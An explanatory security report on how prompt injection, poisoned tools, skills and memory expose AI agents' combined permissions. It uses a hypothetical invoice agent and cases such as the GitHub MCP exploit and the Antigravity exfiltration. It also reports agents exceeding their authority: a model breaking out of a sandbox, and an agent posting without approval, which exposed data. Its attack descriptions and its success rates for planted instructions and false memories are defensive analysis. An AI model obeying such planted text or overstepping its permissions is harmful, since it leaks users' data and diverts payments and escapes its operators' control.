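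Sceptics can also cite this competition. Participants successfully attacked every model, and their successes against each one rose roughly in proportion to their attempts. If the models had only a few weak points, successes would probably have levelled off, although participants could also keep succeeding by reusing one attack with small changes. One template, which told the agent that it was in a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with hardly any rewording. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. General progress in AI does not guarantee resistance either. Across all the models, scores on a science test correlated only weakly with the attack success rate (−0.31), and the correlation could easily have arisen by chance.

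Persistence matters even more in the 2025 competition's results. With a selected set of the competition's strongest attacks, the success rate approached 100% for most models within ten queries. This is a worst-case test, since ordinary attackers don't start with a collection of proven attacks, but it shows that a model that usually resists the first attempt may still fail within a few more.

The sceptics also question how developers measure progress. A defence can score well against a fixed list of old attacks but fail against a new one designed to beat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that such adaptive attacks got past published defences, and Dziemian and colleagues cite it to point out that some of these defences were originally reported to have an attack success rate of zero. Developers don't claim to have finished either. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, writes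 in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

Most of these figures are compatible because the two sides measure different things. The optimists' figures are good evidence that a single attempt is less likely to work on a well-trained model. The sceptics ask whether an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed, and the NCSC's argument about tokens gives a reason to expect that this will often happen. Parameterised queries protect against both single and repeated attempts at SQL injection, but nothing comparable exists inside a language model.

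For the invoice agent, the second question matters more. The impostor can easily send another email from a new address in another supplier's name, and he needs only one payment. A more resistant model would still help, because he would need more attempts and the company would have more time to notice them. David C recommends logging failed tool calls for this reason, since attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. But the mailbox would still be a way in, because changing the model would not change who can write to it.

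## The permissions an agent holds and how they combine

An outsider who gets text into the invoice agent's context can do only what the agent's permissions allow. In a privilege review, each system's owner normally decides which permissions to grant on that system. The mailbox's owner would agree that an invoice agent has to read invoices. The supplier database's owner would agree that it has to look up bank details to check those on the invoice, and the mail administrator would not object to a finance program sending email. Each owner is right about their own system, but together the three grants let a stranger write to the agent, have it look up other suppliers' bank details and receive them by return email.

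Nobody in this review has the job of approving the combination. The agent's seven grants require seven decisions, but they form 21 pairs and 35 groups of three. Some reviews do cover combinations. Finance departments commonly stop one person from both adding a supplier and approving payments to it, a rule called separation of duties. Such rules cover pairs of actions and rarely include reading email, because a clerk who reads a strange message usually still decides for himself what to do next.

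### The lethal trifecta

The best-known test for dangerous combinations comes from Simon Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving an agent all of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images under an attacker's control to reach the model
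- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data to an attacker

If an agent meets all three conditions, an attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make it collect the private data and send it out. If any condition is missing, this kind of theft can't happen, however persuasive the instructions are. Willison's claim that an attacker can do this "easily" is too strong for the most resistant models in the 2026 competition, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

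| Grant to the invoice agent | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read public mailbox | Yes, other suppliers' messages | Yes | No |
| Read supplier portal | Yes, orders | Yes | No |
| Read staff wiki | Yes | If staff paste in emails | No |
| Read supplier records | Yes, bank details | Only through free-text fields | No |
| Fetch web addresses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send email | No | No | Yes |
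| Change bank details | No | No | No |

The invoice agent meets all three conditions several times over. Reading supplier records and fetching web addresses would together be enough, because a web page can contain instructions for the agent and a web request can send bank details out. Removing only the right to send email would still leave the company open to the theft. The last row, changing bank details, contains no "yes", although it is the agent's most dangerous permission.

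Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such thefts possible, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. The vendors fixed most of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. But if a company itself connects tools from several suppliers, no vendor is responsible for the combination.

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, searched public MCP servers for tools that an attacker could use as parts of such a theft. They counted 1,062 of 12,230 tools (8.7%) and 370 of 1,360 servers (27.2%) as usable. They assumed that every server was secure by itself and that the attacker controlled none of them. A tool that only reads web pages can't open private files, whatever instructions a page contains, but a model with both that tool and a file-reading tool can. The figures count usable parts, so they don't show how many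 companies have connected a complete set.

### The Rule of Two

Four months later, Meta published a broader test. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

Changing state means altering something, such as a record or a file. A new session starts with a fresh context, so text from earlier work is no longer in front of the model. Let *a*, *b* and *c* each be 1 if the agent has the property during the session and 0 if it doesn't. The agent may then work alone only if

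a + b + c ≤ 2.

An agent that needs all three properties must be supervised, through human approval or another reliable check. Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege and intends it to apply until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

Meta's main example is an assistant that manages somebody's email. It could satisfy the rule by reading mail only from trusted senders, which removes A, or by working in a test environment without private data, which removes B. It could also write only to trusted recipients, or send a message only after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C. Each version is less useful than the original, and the developer decides which to use.

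Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. It might start by browsing the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems. An attacker's text may still be in the context at that point, so safety depends on which abilities the agent has lost. Meta's short example mentions disabling communication, but if the agent could still alter internal records, a malicious web page could affect them without any data leaving. A careful developer would have to disable the agent's ability to make changes as well.

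The invoice agent has all three properties and works without supervision, so it breaks the rule.

### Cases the two tests misjudge

The tests differ when the company changes what the invoice agent can do. Every version below reads the public mailbox and the supplier records.

| Version of the agent | Trifecta complete? | Breaks the Rule of Two? | Serious loss possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As built | Yes | Yes | Yes |
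| Can change bank details but can't send email or fetch web pages | No | Yes | Yes, a diverted payment |
| Only advises a clerk, who makes all changes | No | No | Yes, if the clerk trusts false advice |
| Only adds to a private daily count of invoices | No | Yes, read literally | No |

In the second version, the false Alder Paper invoice still works, because the impostor wants the agent to change a record and doesn't need to receive any data. Willison (2025) later acknowledged in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta covers only data theft, and welcomed the Rule of Two because it includes changes of state.

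Meta's diagram of the new rule had labelled the combination of untrustworthy inputs and changes of state "safe", provided that the agent had no access to sensitive systems or private data (property B). Willison objected that this combination can still do harm. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

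The reply keeps the rule consistent, but someone still has to decide which systems are sensitive. Suppose the company has another agent that reads suppliers' emails and writes summaries in the staff wiki. Few people would call the wiki a sensitive system, so this agent would appear to have only A and C. But the invoice agent looks up the payment rules in the same wiki, so an outsider who gets a false rule into a summary could change how that agent handles invoices.

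The third version passes both tests because the agent can only answer. The rule does not cover what Meta considers the less serious results of prompt injection, including misinformation in an agent's response. That exclusion is reasonable when a travel assistant recommends a bad restaurant, but if a clerk asks whether Alder's new account number is genuine, a false "yes" could cost as much as a direct change to the record.

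The formula gives a false alarm for the fourth version. Adding one to a count changes state, so if the company applied the formula literally, it would have to supervise an agent that can hardly do any harm. A sensible assessor would ignore the count, but that judgment isn't part of the formula.

It may be simpler to check for the two kinds of harm separately. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), a study of security mistakes in MCP servers, counts a test run as a confidentiality breach if protected content reaches a place the attacker controls. It classes unauthorized high-impact actions, such as sending a message or transferring something of value, under integrity. An assessor who checks for both would not pass the second version of the invoice agent just because it has no exit channel.

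According to *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), an agent can also leak data when every tool call matches the user's intent, because a call's arguments may contain data that the recipient should not get. For example, a clerk might ask the agent to email Alder its payment history, and the agent might attach a spreadsheet that covers every supplier. The paper proposes marking sensitive data when the agent reads it and blocking any call that would send marked data to an unauthorized destination. This rule depends on the data being sent, whereas the trifecta and the Rule of Two depend only on what the agent is able to do.

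Agents have also exceeded their authority with no attacker present. Anthropic reported this year that its model Claude Mythos could, on its own, break out of a sandbox meant to confine it, according to *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026). In March, an agent in everyday use at Meta posted advice on an internal forum without the required approval, according to the tutorial site hackernoobtips (2026). The advice was bad, and company and user data became visible to unauthorized employees for about two hours. An agent that reads only trusted text passes both tests but could still fail in this way, though its permissions would limit the damage.

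### The GitHub case

The best-documented example of a dangerous combination comes from GitHub, where developers keep their code in public or private repositories. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. An agent can use GitHub's MCP server to read issues and repositories and to create pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. Anyone can see the pull requests on a public repository.

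On 26 May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, published a demonstration titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*. They used a GitHub account with a public repository, which held a simple Pac-Man game, and several private ones, which held personal projects and sensitive information about the owner. They connected the account through GitHub's server to Claude Desktop, an application running the model Claude 4 Opus.

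They then filed an issue on the game's repository, as any stranger could have done. In the part Willison quotes in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, they complained that the project's author was not widely recognized and asked for a new chapter based on the introductory files of all the author's repositories. The quoted text seems friendly, if awkward, and mentions neither passwords nor secrecy.

The attack began when the account's owner asked Claude to look at the open issues in the public repository. Claude read the issues and followed the instructions in the planted one. It opened the private repositories and created a pull request on the public one. The pull request, which anyone on the internet could read, contained the names of private repositories, the owner's plan to move to South America, and his salary.

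No one had stolen a password, and GitHub's server worked as intended, so Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem alone by patching the server. The agent had read text from strangers, had access to private repositories and could publish, which completed the trifecta without any use of email.

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so an attentive owner could have stopped the attack. Invariant Labs wrote that many users choose "Always Allow" instead, but gave no figure, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* presents this as the researchers' suspicion. The case was also a demonstration on a prepared account with one model, since superseded, so it shows that the route existed but not how often it would work today.

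Invariant Labs recommended giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs. It also published a rule for its own security product that limits an agent to one repository per session. The rule compares the repository named in each tool call with those in earlier calls and blocks the agent if they differ. The rule would have stopped Claude from moving from the game to the private projects, but it would also stop an agent from comparing two repositories for a developer with a legitimate reason.

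### Rights inherited from a user

According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, Claude could access the private repositories because the server acted through the user's account. The user had asked about one public repository but had connected everything he could open.

In the notation for effective permissions, an agent that acts under a user's login has

E(agent) = E(user).

Only a small part of E(user) may be relevant to the task. *Agentao* (2026), which proposes software to control what agents do, similarly argues that a user who delegates a task doesn't necessarily intend to give the agent unrestricted authority over everything available.

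The invented company avoided this by giving the invoice agent its own service account. If a finance clerk ran the agent under her own login instead, it could open her mailbox, the department's shared folders and perhaps the salary budget, as well as the supplier records. Her access would pass a privilege review because she needs all of it for her job. If ten clerks did the same, the agent would have ten different sets of permissions, depending on who started it.

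When an agent uses a clerk's login, the systems it connects to can't easily detect whether she wanted it to take a particular action. A valid login establishes that she may open the salary budget, but not that she wanted the agent to open it while processing an invoice. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) therefore advises security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts and whether its tasks stay within permitted bounds. A user's login may make clear whom the agent acts for but leave open whether the task is permitted.

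### Tools that can do almost anything

A list of permissions is informative only if each entry describes a limited ability, such as "read supplier records" or "change bank details". If an agent also has a shell, a program that runs whatever commands it receives, the list will include an entry such as "run commands", which covers reading and deleting files, installing software and connecting to other machines.

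What the agent can do with the shell depends on the account it runs under, the programs on the machine and the network connections available. If the account can read a file that contains a key for the payroll system, the agent may be able to use payroll without having been granted access to it. A single shell can thus give the agent both private data and a way to send it out, and any untrusted text that enters the context completes the trifecta.

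OpenClaw, the assistant that many people have made reachable from the internet, has this problem in an extreme form. As *ASTELD* points out, its design puts the model in the same security domain as tools with full system privileges, so instructions in a web page or an email can lead to anything those tools permit. The paper calls prompt injection an "authorization bypass" under these conditions. An outsider without authorization to read a file or install a program can get the agent to do it.

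The name of a less powerful tool can also say little about what an agent can do with it. A database tool may accept any query, and a web tool may accept any address. In Noyan's proposed scheme, each permission corresponds to a credential or other control that a company can issue or withhold. Noyan rejected a broad "internal search" permission because it didn't meet this requirement. Yet the scheme's permission for web requests doesn't distinguish addresses inside the company's network from those on the public internet, even though requests to them can have very different consequences.

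### Exit channels

The GitHub agent published the owner's salary in a pull request, which few people would list as a way to send data out. Willison calls the ways to do this "almost limitless" and mentions web requests, images and links that a user clicks. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to systems that use MCP, adds logs, issue trackers and domain name lookups.

| Exit channel | Where the data travels |
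|---|---|
| Email | In the message or an attachment |
| Web request | In the address, which the site's operator receives |
| Image | In the address from which a browser or mail program loads the picture |
| Link | In the address, once somebody clicks |
| Shared document, issue or pull request | In text that an outsider can open |
| Log | In entries that an attacker reads later |
| Domain name lookup | In the name, which reaches the server responsible for that domain |

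Most permissions that could let an agent send data outside the company aren't recognizable as such in a list of privileges. Permission to edit a document is usually harmless, but if a supplier can open the same document, the agent can pass data to the supplier by writing it there. The person who approved the agent's editing right may not know who else can open the document, and that group can change later without any change to the agent's permissions.

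Restricting who an agent can email may not be enough. Suppose the company allows the invoice agent to email only staff. An attacker could still use an image to get data out, as in EchoLeak, by having the agent send a clerk a message containing an image with bank details in its URL. If the clerk's mail program loads images automatically, the details leave the company even though neither the agent nor the clerk has written to anyone outside it.

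Such leaks are also hard to recognize in logs. *MCP-38* notes that each operation appears legitimate, and only the pattern of data flow reveals the theft. Reading a file and creating an issue are both ordinary operations. A filter that searches for account numbers could miss the data if it is encoded. The agent may also combine several harmless facts into a sensitive one.

PromptArmor later demonstrated an attack on Antigravity, Google's programming environment, which Willison describes on his weblog. A web page presented as a guide for developers contained instructions in tiny type that made the model collect credentials and code from the user's workspace. The model then used a second agent, which controlled a browser, to send the data out by visiting a malicious site.

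### Delegation between agents

In the Antigravity case, one agent handled the private data and another opened the connection. Companies often divide work like this because a specialized agent needs fewer tools. But the division can make a dangerous combination harder to notice if an assessor reviews each agent separately.

Suppose the company splits the invoice agent in two. A reader agent opens emails but cannot change anything. It passes requests to a records agent, which can change bank details but reads no email. Each satisfies the Rule of Two if the assessor counts the reader's messages as trusted. But if the reader copies the impostor's request into its message, the records agent may still change Alder's account number.

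An assessor can calculate this much like nested groups. Let H(a) contain agent *a* and every agent to which it can pass work, directly or through others. The permissions that text read by *a* might reach are then

R(a) = the union of E(b) over all b in H(a).

For the reader agent, R(a) includes the right to change bank details, although E(a) doesn't. R(a) is an upper limit, since the records agent may refuse requests or accept only certain ones. If it accepted only an invoice number, for instance, the reader agent could hardly pass on a paragraph of instructions.

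It would help if the second agent were more skeptical of requests, but there is evidence that models can be less skeptical. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models current in July 2025 by giving agents the same harmful commands in three ways. They counted a model as compromised if it carried out the commands.

| Source of the commands | Models compromised |
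|---|---|
| User's message | 94.4% (17 of 18) |
| Document that the agent retrieved | 83.3% (15 of 18) |
| Another agent | 100% (18 of 18) |

Some models that recognized and refused commands in a document carried them out when another agent passed them on. The researchers concluded that models treat other agents as trustworthy, but they built the test applications themselves, and current models may behave differently. The difference between 17 and 18 of the 18 models is also only one model, so the comparison with documents is stronger evidence. A company still shouldn't count a second agent as an independent check unless it has tested that agent with requests from the first.

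Adding more agents can increase the danger even if none trusts the others too much. Jamshidi and colleagues measured a probability of compromise of 0.24 for OpenClaw with one agent, and 0.86 with seven agents when any one of them could trigger an action. The formula for repeated attempts gives about 0.85 for seven independent chances of 0.24, so the extra chances explain almost all of the increase without any special interaction between the agents. If a majority had to agree before the system acted, the probability for seven independent agents would be about 0.06. The real probability could be higher, because an email that fools one agent may well fool others that run on the same model.

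### What least privilege removes

Security specialists could fairly object that all this is an argument for least privilege, a principle much older than AI agents. Claude didn't need access to the owner's private repositories to look at issues in a public one. If the owner had connected it with a token for the public repository alone, the planted issue could not have exposed his salary. Least privilege would also remove most inherited rights and unused shells.

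Companies could apply the principle more strictly to agents than they do to people. An employee normally keeps the same rights all day, but software can give an agent new credentials for each task. Noyan's proposal has three layers. A fixed ceiling limits the permissions agents in each department can have, and a classifier then selects the ones the current task needs. A final filter removes forbidden combinations, such as reading a database and sending external email. An engineering agent asked to summarize one internal page would get permission only to read the system that holds the page, even though its ceiling includes twelve other tools.

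To prepare a test of this scheme, Noyan had a language model write 600 tasks for a fictional company with six departments, and then had a model label each task with the permissions it needed. A typical task needed two to four of the 15 permissions. If real tasks are similar, agents with fixed permissions have many that they don't need at any given moment. Noyan has not yet tested whether the scheme stops attacks.

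The exercise also showed why companies end up with dangerous combinations. At first, 46 of the generated permission requests exceeded the departments' ceilings, mostly because the ceilings were unrealistic. Engineering, security and data staff all needed outside email, and data analysts needed to fetch information from the web. After Noyan widened some ceilings and clarified the policy, only three violations remained. But the company's policy forbids an agent to read a database and make web requests in the same task. An analyst who wants to add live exchange rates to a sales report may need to do both, and the filter would remove the web permission. Noyan concedes that such bans will disrupt legitimate work unless the rules can distinguish between destinations.

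Least privilege cannot remove any of the invoice agent's seven permissions, because its task requires all of them. The agent has to read messages from outsiders to receive invoices, and it has to change bank details when suppliers switch banks.

Granting permissions task by task wouldn't stop the impostor. Most invoices don't involve a new bank account, so the agent could have the right to change bank details only when somebody asks for a change. But the request arrives by email, so the impostor would obtain the right by asking for it. Similarly, an attacker who can influence a task's description can cause Noyan's classifier to grant more permissions, within the department's ceiling and the bans on combinations. Noyan assumes that an employee describes the task, and his threat model excludes fully autonomous agents like this one.

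The Rule of Two requires supervision for a task that needs the whole combination, but the evidence on human approval is discouraging. Willison reproduces a chart from a controlled study of 1,053 paid developers who were not told which behavior the study was testing. Human review prevented the agent's unwanted action in 13.6% of cases. An automatic mode that decides without asking the user prevented it in 89% and let the other 11% through. Willison agrees that people stop paying attention when they have to click "OK" every few steps, but he worries more about prompt injection than accidental damage.

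A finance clerk who approves a few bank changes a week may do better than a developer who faces constant prompts. But attention alone won't help her if the screen shows only Alder's name and a new account number, both taken from the impostor's email. She would have to call Alder on a number the company already had.

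## Tools, skills and memory that change after the inventory

Suppose the company makes that phone call compulsory for every change of bank details, and the assessor approves the invoice agent on a Monday. The approval covers the tools, instructions and model the agent has that day. By Friday any of these could have changed, even though the agent still has one service account, seven grants and no listening port.

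| Change | Who can make it | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool gets a new description or behaves differently | Its supplier, or anyone who takes over the supplier's server | Hash of the approved description; saved responses to test inputs |
| Skill arrives or changes | Whoever can add files to the agent's skills folder; the skill's author; authors of software it downloads | List of skills with a hash of every file |
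| Agent saves a memory entry | Anyone whose text the agent reads | Log of entries with their dates and sources |
| Model or prompt changes | The model's provider; the company's developers | Model version, prompt history and dated attack tests |

A hash is a short value calculated from a text or file. Editing even one character changes the hash, so software can detect an edit by comparing hashes.

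### Descriptions rewritten after approval

A model chooses tools based on their descriptions, which the scaffolding puts in the context. If a tool comes from an outside MCP server, the supplier writes the description and can change it at any time without asking the company.

Suppose the invoice agent's web tool comes from such a supplier. At approval, the supplier describes it as a tool that fetches a web page. A month later, an intruder on the supplier's server adds to the description that the tool needs the bank details on file to find the right page. If the model complies, it looks up the details and sends them to the intruder in its next request. The agent was already allowed to read the record and call the tool, so its list of privileges is the same before and after the theft.

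Security researchers call such a switch a rug pull. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing tool definitions, explains why users may not notice. After a user approved a tool, the agent's software typically did not fetch and check the full definition again. If the name and version stayed the same, it did not ask the user to approve the tool again. *MCP-38* lists the same weakness a year later, including cases where a supplier swaps the description after a security review.

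The best figures on how often suppliers make changes come from the official MCP registry, a public directory of servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. About 51% had changed their description, software packages or network address. About 41% had changed "silently", keeping the same identifiers while the text or destination changed. This count includes every rewritten description, even a corrected typo. More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor an agent's software can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

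Among the servers that changed in Kraishan's census, the median gap between changes was one day. Across the whole registry, approvals go out of date much more slowly. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the registry for 89 days and found that three-quarters of the servers never changed. Only 11.9% of entries and 3.3% of descriptions changed within 30 days. The results are compatible because Kraishan's percentages leave out servers with a single version, and the servers that changed in that census make up about 21% of the whole registry. Bharti also found that 5% of servers accounted for 61% of the recorded changes.

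Both studies measured the registry's entries, whose descriptions have at most 100 characters. The registry doesn't hold the longer tool descriptions that agents read, so neither study shows how often those change.

Hostile descriptions seem to be rare. Kraishan's scanner found no obvious hidden instructions in the source code of 14,353 servers. However, it searched for fixed patterns and could extract tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. A supplier's live server may also run different code from the published version.

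### New behavior behind the same description

Comparing hashes of descriptions will not reveal a tool whose behavior changes while its description stays the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same test inputs to 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers eleven times over eleven weeks. They pinned each server to a fixed version, but seven tools still changed their responses, three of them after the same version was reinstalled. These changes show that a version number can't guarantee what a tool will do, though they don't prove an attack.

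Chen and colleagues also replaced an agent's tools with versions that had the same descriptions but returned corrupted responses. Nothing the agent could read about the tools had changed, so it had no reason to choose differently. The corruption tainted 15 of 16 tasks, but the agent's task-completion score did not reflect the harm.

Their remedy is to record a tool's responses to a set of test inputs at the time of approval. Before later use, software sends a secret random selection of those inputs and compares the responses with the saved ones. This reduced the number of tainted tasks from 15 to 9. To choose reliably between the genuine tool and its imitations, it is enough to use *m* inputs, where

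m > (2 ÷ γ²) × ln(2N ÷ δ).

Here *N* is the number of candidate tools, δ is the acceptable chance of a wrong choice, and γ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much further an imitation's responses are from the saved ones than the genuine tool's are. A tool that misbehaves only occasionally has a small γ, so catching it takes many more inputs. With one imitation and a 5% chance of error, 36 inputs are enough if γ is 0.5, but the formula gives 877 if γ is 0.1.

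This check misses some changes no matter how many inputs it uses. Two of the replaced tools always passed because no test input triggered their altered behavior. A tool that answers correctly while secretly copying the agent's data elsewhere would also pass.

### What arrives with a skill

A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads and acts on. Installing one usually means copying the folder to where the agent looks for skills. This creates no account and grants no new privilege, but it gives the agent new instructions for using the privileges it already has.

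A skill for the invoice agent might contain instructions for matching invoices to orders. If it also included a rule to treat any change of bank details on headed paper as approved, the agent could apply that rule with its existing grants. A skill that depended on running commands would fail because the invoice agent has no shell, but on a developer's laptop it might be able to reach everything the developer can.

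In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured what skills on public marketplaces could do. Between 28 July and 25 August 2026, they scanned 6,309 listings by 2,392 publishers, with 3,947 listings from skillsmp and 2,362 from ClawHub. They sampled by popularity, using stars on skillsmp and downloads on ClawHub, and left out unused skills and the most popular ones, which others already examine.

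The scan began with a language model reading every file in the folder without running anything. Simple programs also searched for warning signs such as passwords in the code and invisible characters. Another check looked up the outside software that each skill relied on.

An agent then ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment that recorded its processes, tool calls and network traffic. For most listings, a model from a different company judged the recording. Earlier studies had run only skills that already looked suspicious, so they couldn't show how much access ordinary skills involve.

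| Evidence in the skill's files | Share of listings |
|---|---|
| At least one elevated capability | 70% |
| Running shell commands | About 50% |
| Reading files | 35% |
| Writing files | 31% |
| Sending data over the network | 31% |
| Using credentials | 13% |

Having these capabilities does not make a listing malicious. The scanner judged only 5.4% of the listings suspicious or malicious, and about a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were openly offensive security tools. But 628 listings, about 10%, combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta. Of the 1,621 listings with the highest exposure scores, four in five were judged harmless. A company that only checks whether a skill is malicious would therefore approve most of the skills that could do serious damage if an attacker influenced the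 agent.

In the sandbox recordings, only 518 skills, about one in twelve, used a shell during their run, fewer than the static reading suggests. One run exercises few of the things a skill can do, so this doesn't refute the 50% figure. The 518 may also include cases where the skill didn't cause the shell use, because in a smaller set of control runs the test agent used a shell even without the skill.

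### A declaration that grants approval

The skill format has an optional field where the author lists tools that the agent may use without asking the user for confirmation. In at least one major agent, every other tool remains available with the usual prompts. If a skill lists only a file-reading tool, the agent can read files without asking and can still ask to run a command. The field resembles a phone app's permissions list, but a phone app can't use a permission it hasn't requested.

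Pandey and colleagues could parse this part of 6,061 listings, of which only 770 (12.7%) declared any tools. They compared these declarations with the capabilities inferred from the files.

| Declaration | Listings | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Omits something the skill can do | 457 | 59% |
| Lists something the skill doesn't need | 304 | 39% |
| Matches | 166 | 22% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because 157 declarations had both kinds of error. An omission misleads a reviewer, but the agent will still ask before it uses the missing tool. An unnecessary entry is more dangerous in practice because it removes a confirmation prompt. Even an honest author can't declare access to credentials, because the field has no way to express it.

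The count of 770 is the most reliable of these results because a program can read the field without judgment. The 59% depends on the scanner's assessment of what each skill can do, which came mainly from a model. A repeat scan of 89 listings gave the same threat verdict only 84% of the time. People read 140 harmless-looking skills in full and found no missed threat, but this doesn't validate the capability percentages. The sample can't represent either marketplace as a whole, and one publisher supplied 266 of the listings.

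The researchers also have a commercial interest, since three of the five work for Metano Labs, which built and runs the scanner. They disclose this, but they have not released the scan reports, and no outside party has evaluated the scanner. The figures are good evidence that reviewers should read the whole folder, but a company shouldn't use them to estimate the risk of a particular skill.

Reading the folder once isn't enough either. Of the 2,871 skills that relied on outside software, 99% didn't specify an exact version of at least one dependency. The next time such a skill installs that dependency, it may get different code, even if neither the skill's author nor the company has changed a file.

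### An email that becomes a rule

Some agents have persistent memory, meaning their software saves text from one session and returns it to the context in later ones. This can spare users from repeating preferences, but it can also preserve an attacker's instruction.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the invoice agent. An email falsely states that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might forward one invoice. If the agent has memory, its software may save the claim as the user's preference, and the agent may then forward every later invoice too, without another email from the attacker. Deleting the original email doesn't delete the saved preference.

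To measure such effects, they gave agents a series of tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. They added an attacker's text to one tool result in the first session and changed nothing else. Each later session started with a fresh context, so the text could return only through memory. The table gives results for five memory systems with the model GPT-5.6 Luna. The last column gives the results after another model repeatedly revised the attacker's text to suit each system.

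| Memory system | Runs that stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent acted on it | Acted on, revised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

The agent obeyed the unrevised text immediately in 21% to 25% of runs, but four of the five memory systems stored it almost every time. The test gave the memory system a record of the whole session, including tool results, so the system could save the text even if the model had ignored it. A company that tests only how its agent reacts to a malicious email would count most of these runs as safe.

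Mem0 stored the text less often, possibly because it extracts facts from a session instead of keeping the original wording. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) also found lower rates for systems that rewrite content before saving it, but rewriting didn't stop the attack in either study.

These rates are for memories that started empty. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 48 ordinary conversations and mixed all four kinds of work, agents acted on the attacker's text in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. A low rate per task can still add up over a run, and with Memora the agent acted on the text at least once in 45% of those runs.

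Other studies report much higher rates. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, the attack averaged a 98% success rate at planting its text and an activation rate of about 60%. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cautions that an earlier attack achieved similar rates in largely idealized conditions. Its rates were over 95% for storage and over 70% for attack success on most datasets.

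Much of the difference comes from which later tasks the researchers count. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) separated later requests related to the planted memory from unrelated ones. When the memory was meant to change an agent's actions, the whole attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related requests, depending on the model, but in no more than 5% of unrelated ones. The invoice agent does the same kind of work all day, so a false rule about invoices would be relevant to nearly every task. The rates for related requests are therefore the better guide for such a specialized agent.

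The attack also works outside laboratory setups. Pulipaka and colleagues manually tried 25 attacks on each of three public chat services, and ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases. This isn't a fair estimate of the success rate, because the researchers had picked attacks that had already succeeded.

Memory is one more content source, and text can reach it from all the others. In the earlier notation, T(memory) contains the public mailbox, so W(memory) includes everyone who can send an email. Some agents increase the risk by giving saved text a privileged place. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes an agent, Hermes, that loads its memory into the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, at the start of every session. An outsider's text can then be among the instructions the model is supposed to trust most.

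A useful memory log records when the agent saved each entry and which message or page it came from. Without the source, a reviewer can't tell a clerk's preference from an impostor's. The log also has to link copies of the same entry. With A-MEM, about 40% of the later sessions that retrieved the unrevised text received a copy that the system had written after the first save, and deleting the original entry would not have removed those copies.

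### A new model or prompt

Changing an agent's model or prompt doesn't alter its tools, skills or memory entries, but the agent may react differently to the same text. Pulipaka and colleagues tried to plant memories that would affect an agent's later actions. When the model controlled its own memory, they succeeded 97% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 6.5% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A company that switched between these models to save money could quickly become much more or less exposed.

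Prompts matter too, and the same prompt can protect one model better than another. For memories meant to influence conversation, optimized defensive instructions cut the attack's success rate from 99.4% to zero on GPT-5.4 and from 95% to 6.2% on Kimi-K2.6. After the attack was adapted to those instructions, it succeeded 2.6% of the time on GPT-5.4 but 64.6% on Kimi. The company therefore can't rely on a test result after the model or prompt changes.

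Developers can keep every version of the prompt in the same system as their code. The model's version is harder to record if the company requests the model by a general name that the provider can point to a newer release. The company should request a fixed version where the provider offers one, and otherwise log any version information returned with each response.

### Events that should trigger a reassessment

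Official schedules for ordinary inventories range from days to months. An email that the invoice agent reads can become a memory entry minutes later and affect the next invoice. Scanning the network every hour wouldn't help, because a port scanner doesn't read memory entries or tool descriptions.

If the company used 20 servers from the registry that changed at the average rate Bharti measured, two or three of their entries would change in 30 days and about four in 89 days. A quarterly review would therefore find several approvals out of date. The 89-day figure is less certain because it is based mostly on data from the registry's early months.

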